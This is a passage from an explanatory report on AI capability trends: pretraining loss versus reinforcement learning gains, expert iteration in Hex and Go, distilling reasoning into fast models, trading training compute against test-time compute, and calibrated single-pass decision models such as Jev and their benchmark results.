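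GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model from a much larger pretraining effort, scored 10 points above GPT-4o, while o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost no improvement in loss. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but several other things changed too. OpenAI says it trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which also taught them to write far more before answering. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that reasoning training also included further training on high-quality data. Two base models with similar loss on OpenAI's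 code may also know different things about other subjects.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more computation per answer arrived within a few months of each other. The 22 points therefore measure their combined effect. DeepSeek's R1-Zero better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because its developers added only that to a pretrained model. But part of its gain on the AIME came from the longer answers it learned to write.

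The comparison also can't show whether the ability was new. Most tests in such an index score a model on one answer or the average of a few. If GPT-4o's base model used a skill once in a hundred attempts and reasoning training led o3 to use it nearly every time, the score would rise just as it would for a new skill. Pass@k results for both base models would help distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI has not published them.

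### How far the gains spread

If reasoning training improved models only on the kinds of task they practised, a general index could exaggerate the improvement. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise their models for particular tests. It studied four measures of progress and found that one did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived. That measure was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions.

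Three researchers who train models discussed this risk in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which AI becomes extremely good at anything people turn into a test or training environment but never generalises well beyond those tests and environments. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice.

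John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed that progress could plausibly disappoint in this way. He added that models' weaker judgment and limited ability to check their own work still hold them back. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, was unsure how far the current combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best possible learning system.

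### The faster fall in loss during 2026

OpenAI's base models improved surprisingly little between 2023 and late 2025 by the company's own measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming almost three years apart. It attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to reasoning models and other training after pretraining, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

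Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the simplest explanation is a backlog. On this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, using computing power that had grown in the meantime. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president Greg Brockman had described a base model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, the steep part of the line may not last.

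Some of the change could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. The private test set is small, and recent models may have trained on more code. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also affects the average loss per token. A passage with a total loss of 30 averages 1.0 if the tokenizer splits it into 30 tokens and 1.2 if it splits it into 25, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have hidden some improvement between those models. GPT-4o and o3 both use the newer tokenizer, so comparing them avoids this problem.

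Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress comes from outside the base model's ability to predict text. The analysis covered 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. It fitted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to a formula of this form:

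score = a + b × loss + 6.9 × years

The last term means that scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models whose base models were equally good. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace did not depend on lower pretraining loss, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 35% to 75%. Measuring loss on web pages instead of code made little difference, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of test data distorted its trend.

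The time term includes everything that improved after pretraining and anything about pretraining that loss doesn't measure. It may include some optimisation for tests, which Epoch AI suspects is more common among open models. Ivanov left out models without reasoning training, so the estimate excludes the initial jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1.

Kaplan concludes from the same kind of evidence that a low pretraining loss implies a minimum level of capability but not a maximum, because later training can make the same base model much more capable. The strongest recent results come from improvements in both stages. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI links its first groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76, far below o3's. Developers were also devoting much of their effort to RLVR by then,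 so we cannot tell from those results how much the better base model would have achieved without it.

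## Turning deliberation into fast judgment, and the price of each

When a slow procedure works out a good answer, developers can keep it as a training example. A fast network trained on enough of these examples will often give similar answers in one pass. If the slow procedure uses that same network, as tree search does, then improving the network also improves the procedure, which can then supply better examples for the next round.

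The chess network that learned from Stockfish went through only the first half of this loop. Stockfish never used the new network, so its labels did not improve.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, built the whole loop for Hex. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The method, called expert iteration, repeats four steps:

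1. The current network plays games against itself, and the program picks one position from each game, because positions from the same game are too alike.
2. A tree search guided by the network studies each position.
3. The program stores each position with the result of the search, and trains a new network to predict the result from the position.
4. The search switches to the new network.

Storing the share of the search's visits that each move received is better than storing only the move the search chose. In the earlier example of tree search, the network gave three moves prior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search then visited them 69, 24 and 7 times. Training on the shares moves the network's probabilities towards 69%, 24% and 7%, whereas training on the chosen move alone would push them towards 100%, 0% and 0% and lose the information that the second move was nearly as good.

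The loss is the cross-entropy between the shares and the network's probabilities p(a):

L = −Σ (n(a) / n) × ln p(a)

Here n(a) is the number of visits to move a, and n is the total number of visits. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on each kind of target. Both networks predicted the search's top move about equally often, but the one trained on visit shares played about 50 rating points stronger.

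The first search had no network to guide it and judged moves by playing 10,000 partly random games from each position. After training on about 400,000 of the search's results, a network that chose moves in a single pass won 87 of 162 games against it.

The network then guided the search, and this version won 97% of its games against the original search. Running the network halved the speed of the search, but it improved play far more than using the same computation for extra simulated games. With twice as many simulated games, the original search won only 56% of its games against the unmodified version.

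After more rounds, the networks became stronger than the full searches from earlier in training. The final program, with search, won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when each ran 10,000 simulations per move.

Progress in each round depends on how much the search improves on its network and how much of that improvement the next network can learn. If extra search barely changes the choice of move, the next network has little new to learn. If the search finds better moves for reasons the network cannot pick up in one pass, the system still needs the search to find them.

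### AlphaGo Zero

David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind independently developed the same method for Go and described the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Anthony and colleagues estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their own program.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its practice games. For every position, it stored the share of visits to each move, π(a), and the eventual result of the game, z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network learned to predict both, with this loss:

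L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

The network's output v is its prediction of the game's result, which the search uses to evaluate a position without playing the game to the end. The last term penalizes large parameters. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network replaced the current one only after winning at least 55% of a set of test games against it.

The largest version played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. The table compares it with earlier versions of AlphaGo.

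| Player | Uses search | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo in 2015, when it beat the European champion Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo in 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | Yes | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's network, choosing moves in a single pass without search, played almost as well as the 2015 version of AlphaGo did with search. But adding search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by another 2,130 Elo points. With a gap that large, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Training passed some of the search's strength to the network, but a better network also gave the search a better starting point, so the full program stayed well ahead.

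Go suits this loop unusually well because a program can perfectly simulate the consequences of any move and determine the winner from the rules. Language models usually lack both advantages.

### Training away the written steps

Distillation means training a model to reproduce the outputs of another model or of a slower procedure. For language models, the slower procedure can be the model's own written reasoning. Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta tested this on the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024).

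Yu and colleagues first had a model answer questions using a method that takes extra steps, such as rewriting the question before answering it. They had no answer key, so they sampled several attempts at each question and kept the answers on which the attempts agreed. They then deleted the intermediate text and trained the model to give the final answer directly.

| Task | Direct answers before | With extra steps | Direct answers after distillation |
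|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of several words | 30% | 44.5% | 98% |
| Working out which way up a coin is after a series of possible flips | 56% | 77% | 76% |
| Answering trivia when the question includes a misleading opinion | 52% | 76% | 81% |

On two of the tasks, the distilled model did better than the slow method it was distilled from. The filter explains much of this improvement, because it has about the same effect as voting.

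None of the three tasks needs a long chain of dependent steps. Each last letter depends only on its own word. The coin's final side depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and a network can count the flips in parallel. For the trivia questions, the model has to learn to ignore the opinion.

The same approach failed on school maths problems, where the model's direct answers remained far less accurate than those it reached through written reasoning. These problems often need several calculations, each using the result of the one before.

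A more gradual method trains the network to do more of the reasoning internally. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber first trained models to write out every step. They then removed a few tokens from the start of the reasoning, trained the model again, and repeated this until no steps were left. GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy this way. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it could not get beyond four digits.

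The transfer was only partial on school maths. Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, solved about 51% of the problems without writing any steps, compared with 38% after ordinary training on answers alone and 68% when it wrote out the steps.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues found that ordinary training settled on a solution that failed to link digits far apart in the two numbers. A small network learned the task once they also trained it to predict the running sums. The obstacle was therefore in the training, which agrees with the mathematical result that multiplication can be done in a single pass.

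These experiments suggest that distillation works best for habits, such as ignoring a misleading hint, and for calculations that a network can do largely in parallel. Long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before still require the model to write out the steps.

The length of problem that commercial models can solve without written steps has doubled roughly every year since 2019 on the 43 benchmarks in Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Developers don't publish enough to show how much of this growth comes from distillation and how much from larger networks or better data.

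### Small models that keep the steps

Developers more often use distillation to pass reasoning from a large model to a smaller one. The small model still writes out its steps, but each token takes less computation.

DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the 800,000 examples it had collected while making R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model of the same size, that model scored only 47%. Copying the good ways of reasoning that R1 had already found was easier for a smaller model than discovering them through reinforcement learning.

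The copying can be more efficient if the small model learns from its own attempts. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes an answer and the large model supplies probabilities for every token. This gives the small model feedback on each step, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for the whole attempt. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model, which initially scored 55% on the AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 hours.

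Very small models benefit less from training on a strong model's long solutions. Yuetai Li and colleagues, in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), found that models with up to about 3 billion parameters often learned more from short, simple ones.

Distillation can be repeated if the improved model produces better examples for the next round. R1's training included one such round, in which DeepSeek retrained the original pretrained model on the best solutions from an intermediate version. Filtering turned that version's occasional successes into a set of good training examples, which tree search provides in Go.

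Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of AI capability has been falling by a median factor of about 73 a year. This makes it cheaper to generate reasoning for training, so companies can afford more turns of the loop, but public data cannot show how many they actually run.

### The exchange rate

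A system's performance can improve through more training or through more test-time compute, which is the computation it uses to answer a question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares more training to better intuition and more test-time compute to better methodical thinking. Several researchers have measured how much of one can replace the other.

The clearest measurement comes from the board game Hex. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards of different sizes. For the 9×9 board, Jones saved networks at many stages of training and tested them with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. A program with 10 times the training compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute to play equally well. This held until the search shrank to a single position.

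Jones had expected test-time search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. The amounts are still very unequal. According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), one of Jones's networks needed about 4.12 million arithmetic operations for each position in the search, so searching 64 positions took about 264 million. The longest training runs on the 9×9 board took about 10^17 operations, enough for nearly 400 million moves with 64-position searches. Test-time compute has to improve only one move, while training has to improve play in every position the network might face.

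How well a smaller language model can make up for its size by computing longer before it answers depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times its size on competition maths problems. The large model answered once, while the small model could revise its answers or search through possible solutions with the help of a learned scorer.

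Both models had the same total budget for pretraining and answering questions. If the large model is M times the size of the small one, the small model can use this many times its normal computation on each answer:

M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

R is the number of tokens the model generates in use, divided by the number of tokens in its pretraining. The 3 appears because training takes about six operations per parameter per token, while generating text takes about two. A model that will answer fewer questions can use more computation on each. With M at 14, the small model can use about 258 times its normal computation if R is 0.16, but only about 16 times if R is 22.

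The small model with extra test-time compute usually did better on easy and medium questions, especially when R was low, while the larger model was usually the better choice for hard questions or heavy use. On the hardest questions, extra attempts and revisions barely helped at any compute budget because the small model almost never came close to a solution.

Snell and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty using 2,048 attempts at each, and did not count the compute this took. The small model also needed special training before it could revise or score answers well. The comparison therefore somewhat favors test-time compute.

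Later work found even larger gains from a well-chosen method. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on the MATH-500 problems. The best method varied with the model, the difficulty of the problem and the learned scorer. The result shows that the small model could often produce a right answer to these problems for the scorer to find, but it does not show that the small model knows as much as the large one.

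Ruiloba Portilla used the published scores of many models to estimate how many more tokens models need when they are trained with less computation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with around 10^25 operations reached 70% with about 111,000 tokens. Models trained with a tenth of that computation needed about 1.6 million tokens, or 14 times as many. (The analysis reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but its token counts give 14.) Models with less training tend to be smaller and use less computation per token, so the difference in computation used to answer the questions is probably less than 14 times.

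This is close to Jones's figure, but the agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the language models differed in their data and training methods as well as in their computing budgets. A comparison of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were released together, shows how much the rate varies by task. The larger model used nine times as much training computation. On a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller one from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more.

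### When more training pays for itself

Training is a one-off expense, while a company pays for test-time compute with every question:

total cost = training cost + number of questions × cost per question

Suppose a model costs $10 million to train and 15 cents per question to run because it has to reason at length. At Jones's exchange rate, a model with ten times the training would perform equally well at a fifteenth of the cost per question, or 1 cent. The company would spend an extra $90 million on training and save 14 cents per question, so it would break even after about 643 million questions.

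| Questions | $10 million model at 15 cents | $100 million model at 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $11.5 million | $100.1 million |
| 100 million | $25 million | $101 million |
| 643 million | $106 million | $106 million |
| 5 billion | $760 million | $150 million |

At the break-even point, the company would have spent about $96 million on answering questions with the cheaper model, or 9.6 times what that model cost to train. The exchange rate between training and test-time compute hardly affects this multiple. It would be 10 if ten times the training replaced 10 times the test-time compute, and 9.1 if it replaced 100 times. The number of questions matters much more, and a popular chatbot can receive vastly more of them than a tool for a few research groups.

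Distillation can lower the break-even point substantially. Suppose the company spends $3 million to have its $10 million model answer 20 million practice questions, and another $2 million to train a fast model to give the same answers. If the fast model costs 1 cent per question instead of 15, the company recovers the extra $5 million after about 36 million questions. But this works only for skills that transfer to the fast model. If the fast model gets the hard questions wrong, the company still has to pay the original model's 15 cents for each of them.

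### Gains that stop and gains that continue

These calculations assume that a model can make good use of whatever computation it gets. James Tillman of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) that this was probably untrue of early reasoning models.

Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on any task in training. If it is later given a budget of a million tokens, its answers may stop improving after 100,000 tokens, or they may keep improving well past that length. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

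One unusually long training task would hide the effect if the limit were simply the maximum. Tillman therefore sets the limit, N, so that 99% of the training computation went to tasks that used no more than N each. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond it:

- **The ceiling** is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising.
- **The slope** compares the gains beyond N with those the earlier trend predicts. If a model scores 60 at N, and the trend predicts 70 at ten times N but the model scores 65, the slope is 0.5.

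Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that models like o1 and R1 stopped improving at about their training limit. On this account, companies began to exceed that limit only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders cannot check this directly because companies do not publish how much computation they used on each training task.

Tests of AI agents fit this history. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in an earlier analysis of cybersecurity tasks that, until recently, a larger budget had rarely changed the results. Many models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes.

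Newer models make much better use of large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of cybersecurity tasks, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. METR (2026) similarly reports that new models tend to improve most on earlier ones at high levels of spending, where they reach scores that the earlier models could hardly have reached however much was spent.

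Better ways of managing a long record of work also help. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task has to shorten its record as it goes. *CliffCompaction* (Dettmers, 2026) presents a method that cuts old material without rewriting it, which keeps errors from building up through repeated summaries. On a test of writing faster code for graphics processors, an agent using this method made the code 2.23 times as fast after 200 steps and 3.58 times as fast after 400.

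This is strong evidence that models can use far more computation than before, but weaker evidence of compute extrapolation. Companies may have started training on much longer tasks, in which case 50 million tokens could still be within the limit set by training. Longer tasks also take more tokens to complete. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens rose roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. Some of the gain from a larger budget therefore comes from giving the agent enough tokens to finish the task.

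Ruiloba Portilla found that performance levelled off in every period, though newer models could generally use more tokens before it did. The analysis mostly used tests made up of separate questions, which give a model fewer chances to try something and see whether it worked.

### Why rare, hard problems favour deliberation

Fast learning works best on questions that come up often, because they supply plenty of training examples and the cost of training is spread over many answers. But a mathematician with one unsolved problem may have no similar solutions for a model to learn from, and a model trained specially for that problem might answer only one question.

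If a model's gains stop at its training limit, spending more than that on a problem doesn't help. The developer would have to raise the limit by training on longer tasks. If reinforcement learning uses a million attempts at $1 each, raising the budget to $100 per attempt would increase the bill from $1 million to $100 million. If gains continue past the limit, a mathematician can instead spend $100, or $10,000, on the one problem that matters without retraining the model.

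The advantage shrinks if the slope is low, since each further gain then takes much more computation. It also depends on whether the model can detect progress toward a solution. Tillman expects higher ceilings in mathematics and cybersecurity, where partial progress is easier to recognise. AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions.

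## Decision models that return probabilities instead of text

A decision model takes a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer in a single pass without generating text. It can be used for questions that software may have to answer thousands of times an hour, such as whether an email is spam, which team should handle a complaint, or whether an AI agent should try the same tool again or stop. An ordinary language model can also answer these questions, but the company's software then has to extract a decision from the text, and the company pays for every token.

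Spam filters have worked in much the same way for decades, but each one needs training for its own task. The new decision models accept almost any question and set of answers that a user can describe in words.

TypeSafe AI released the first of these products, Jev, in September 2026, and OpenAI and Microsoft launched competing products within about a month. TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, had worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), Almeida recalls thinking that chat models might lead to AGI, then deciding that something important was missing because such capable models had automated so little.

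### One request from start to finish

A request to Jev contains a "state", which can be any text or structured record, and one or more questions about it. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes three types of question. A Choice question has up to 255 options, a Score question has a scale of 2 to 10 levels, each with a description, and a Noul question (short for Bernoulli) has a yes-or-no answer.

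Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives the example of a support ticket. A customer writes that a third payout this week has bounced, that two contractors need paying by Friday, and that the company's status page shows no problems. The request contains four questions about the ticket.

| Question | Type | Possible answers | Jev's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this ticket? | Choice | Billing, technical, account, sales | Billing, 97% |
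| Does the customer need a reply today? | Noul | Yes, no | Yes, 89% |
| How frustrated is the customer? | Score | Calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated, angry | Frustrated, 66%; average level 2.34 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | Noul | Yes, no | Yes, 7% |

The average level counts "calm" as 0 and "angry" as 3. Since 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34, Jev must have given almost all of the remaining 34% to "angry". Ordinary code can act on these numbers, for example by sending the ticket straight to the billing team if that probability is above 90%. Jev answered in 0.45 seconds, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds to give the same four answers in writing.

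Almeida writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", but this is true only in the sense that Jev always returns one of the permitted answers. If the ticket belonged with a fraud team that was missing from the list, Jev would still divide 100% of the probability among the four listed teams. Adding an option for uncertainty may not solve the problem. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), the right choice on 162 questions was an option to admit not knowing the answer. Jev picked it only 10.5% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 8.6%.

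### What the developers have disclosed

TypeSafe says that Jev has a new architecture and was trained with a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). The name suggests that the goal is probabilities that match how often the answers are right. But *Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes that the architecture, training data and reward are secret. TypeSafe also says that Jev reads the state once and answers every question in parallel, but *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check this.

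More is public about some of Jev's rivals. Microsoft built Microsoft-Decision-1 by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to do single-pass scoring. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) gives its price as 4.2 cents per million input tokens, the same as Jev's. Microsoft reports that the model had the highest accuracy across 36 benchmarks. OpenAI's Decisions API offers a similar service using GPT-6 Luna, one of the company's cheaper language models. Roitman dates the API's launch to October 6 and lists a new version of Jev, released eight days later, that accepts images.

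Developers can also build decision models by distilling an open language model's own reasoning, as *General Decision Models* (2026) describes. The larger of the two resulting models, with 27 billion parameters, performed about as well as Jev on a benchmark of 36 datasets.

An ordinary language model can do a similar job without further training. A developer labels the options A, B, C and so on, runs the model once and reads the probability it gives each letter as the next token. Comparing this method with Jev helps show how much a specialized decision model adds.

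### Scoring a probability

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) stresses that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and cannot guarantee that any one answer is right.

A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 85 right, then gives another 100 at 60% and gets 63 right. The gaps are 5 and 3 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 4 points.

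Calibration alone is not enough to make a model useful. If half the answers to a set of questions are "yes", a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated but tells the user nothing. The Brier score also measures how well a model separates likely answers from unlikely ones:

B = Σ (p(o) − t(o))²

Here p(o) is the model's probability for option o, t(o) is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and the sum runs over all the options. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The table shows how the score of a yes-or-no model that is right 80% of the time depends on the probability it gives its chosen answer.

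| Stated probability | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.0002 | 1.96 | 0.39 |

The model gets its best average score by stating 80%, its true success rate. A developer could therefore train a model to be calibrated by rewarding low Brier scores. TypeSafe has not disclosed whether RLCD works this way.

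### System1-Arena

*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 30 models: 10 decision models, 13 open language models and 7 closed ones. The benchmark has 92,125 questions from 268 public sources and 138 simulated environments in which a model must choose a series of actions. The questions range from spotting phishing emails to judging whether a software patch fixes a fault.

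The decision models returned probabilities directly, and the closed language models wrote them out as numbers. For most of the open language models, Chen and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer labels after one pass. They turned reasoning off where possible and set it to the lowest level for the five models that cannot run without it, including Claude Opus 5.5.

The main comparison covers 78,362 questions that do not involve an agent's actions.

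| Model | How it answered | Accuracy | Brier score | Median time | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | After brief reasoning | 81.1% | 0.232 | 2.3 s | $10.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Without reasoning | 77.4% | 0.340 | 1.4 s | $2.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Without reasoning | 73.9% | 0.474 | 0.06 s | Run locally |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | Decision model | 73.0% | 0.343 | 0.23 s | Run locally |
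| Jev | Decision model | 72.6% | 0.349 | 0.32 s | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Without reasoning | 71.2% | 0.461 | 1.3 s | $0.14 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Decision model | 70.9% | 0.369 | 0.30 s | $0.04 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | Decision model | 68.6% | 0.424 | 0.14 s | $0.11 |

Jev was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 Luna, cost about a third as much, took about a quarter of the time, and gave much better probabilities. Opus was 8.5 percentage points more accurate than Jev, but it cost about 200 times as much as Jev and about 70 times as much as GPT-6 Luna.

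Opus's lead depended on the kind of question. On safety and moderation, Jev scored 86.7% and Opus 86.2%. On questions about structured data, such as tables, Opus led 95.2% to 78.7%. Forecasting questions, such as which of three energy commodities would rise most in price over 90 days, were hard for nearly every model. The best decision model on these questions, OpenAI's Decisions API, got 48.3% right, compared with 61.6% for Opus.

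Reasoning accounts for only part of the gap between Opus and Jev, because GPT-6 Sol beat Jev by almost five points without reasoning. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is a better test. With a limit of 2,048 reasoning tokens, the open model Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%. But its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, far above its accuracy, and its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. Very short reasoning could reduce accuracy, as it did for DiffusionGemma, which fell from 69.7% to 56.3% with a limit of 128 tokens.

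Two other comparisons separate the effect of training from the effect of the interface. Microsoft-Decision-1 scored 5.6 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B, the model Microsoft built it from, so training for decisions helped. OpenAI's Decisions API gave better probabilities than GPT-6 Luna, the same model with an ordinary text interface, but scored 2.6 points lower, so asking for probabilities instead of text does not by itself make a model more accurate.

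### When each decision affects the next

In a closed-loop task, each action changes the situation the system faces next. System1-Arena's 138 environments include web shopping, customer service, coding, games and driving. At each step, a program describes the situation and lists the available actions, and the model's top choice becomes the next action. In some games and driving tasks, the simulated world keeps moving while the model decides, so a slow model acts on old information.

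Chen and colleagues report success rates for 127 of the environments, along with the models' accuracy on separate questions about single steps from recorded tasks.

| Model | Accuracy on single steps | Success in closed loops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 32.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.1% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 67.8% | 17.4% |
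| OpenAI Decisions API | 67.2% | 16.9% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 65.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 5.7% |
| Best of four small decision models | 46.4% | 3.1% |

The four small decision models have between 0.4 and 8 billion parameters, and none succeeded more than 3.1% of the time. Gemma-4-31B did better, but it also answered in one pass without reasoning, so its lead must come from its size, its training or some other difference between the models. The gap is not evidence that closed loops need deliberation.

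Training clearly matters, since Microsoft-Decision-1 succeeded more than twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same number of parameters. The closed-loop results do not include Opus or the other leading reasoning models, so this comparison cannot show how much deliberation would help.

Accuracy on single steps did not reliably predict success in the loops. Vega, Jev and Qwen3.5-9B all got 67.8% of the single steps right, but their success in the loops differed widely. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors build up, because one wrong action can change every situation that follows. The single-step scores are also not fully comparable, because Jev and Vega returned no answer to about 13% of the single-step questions, which counted as errors, while Qwen3.5-9B answered them all.

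Deußer and colleagues saw some of these failures in text-based games. Jev completed 35% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 54.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, again with reasoning turned off. Jev often repeated actions that had had no effect. In FrozenLake, where the player must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, Jev almost never moved away from the goal to get around a hole.

### What Jev misses in one pass

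Jev does very well when an answer depends on the general meaning of a short text. Deußer and colleagues tested it on 37 public datasets without giving it examples. It identified the language of a text 99.6% of the time and judged whether film reviews were favourable with 93–97% accuracy. It scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning on 27 of the datasets, though many of the differences were small. Both models did worse in languages with little training data and on questions with subtle distinctions between labels. Some of Jev's success may come from having seen the test questions in training, which Deußer and colleagues could not rule out.

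Jev was less accurate when it had to combine several pieces of information. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, gave it logs of people joining and leaving projects. Jev could always find what a person did on a particular day. But when it had to identify which projects a person belonged to after 16 changes, it was right only 53–80% of the time, depending on the length of the log.

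Jev could combine the changes but lost track of them among similar records, which is a different difficulty from the card-tracking problem, though the two look alike. Jev tracked all 16 changes correctly every time when Yang and colleagues removed everyone else's entries, and scored 99% when they replaced those entries with ordinary essay text. Better training might fix the difficulty, since an open decision model with 27 billion parameters got 93% right on the shorter logs.

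On the shorter logs with at least two changes, written reasoning also raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 77% in one pass to 96%.

Yang and colleagues then gave Jev 738 questions from existing tests. Jev correctly answered 97.5% of those that Qwen3.8-27B got right in one pass, but only 74% of those that Qwen got wrong. Some of this gap comes from sorting the questions by Qwen's results, since questions that one model gets wrong tend to be harder for others too. Jev's accuracy also fell as the questions took more reasoning, from 99% when Qwen needed fewer than 250 tokens to 50% when Qwen needed more than 4,000.

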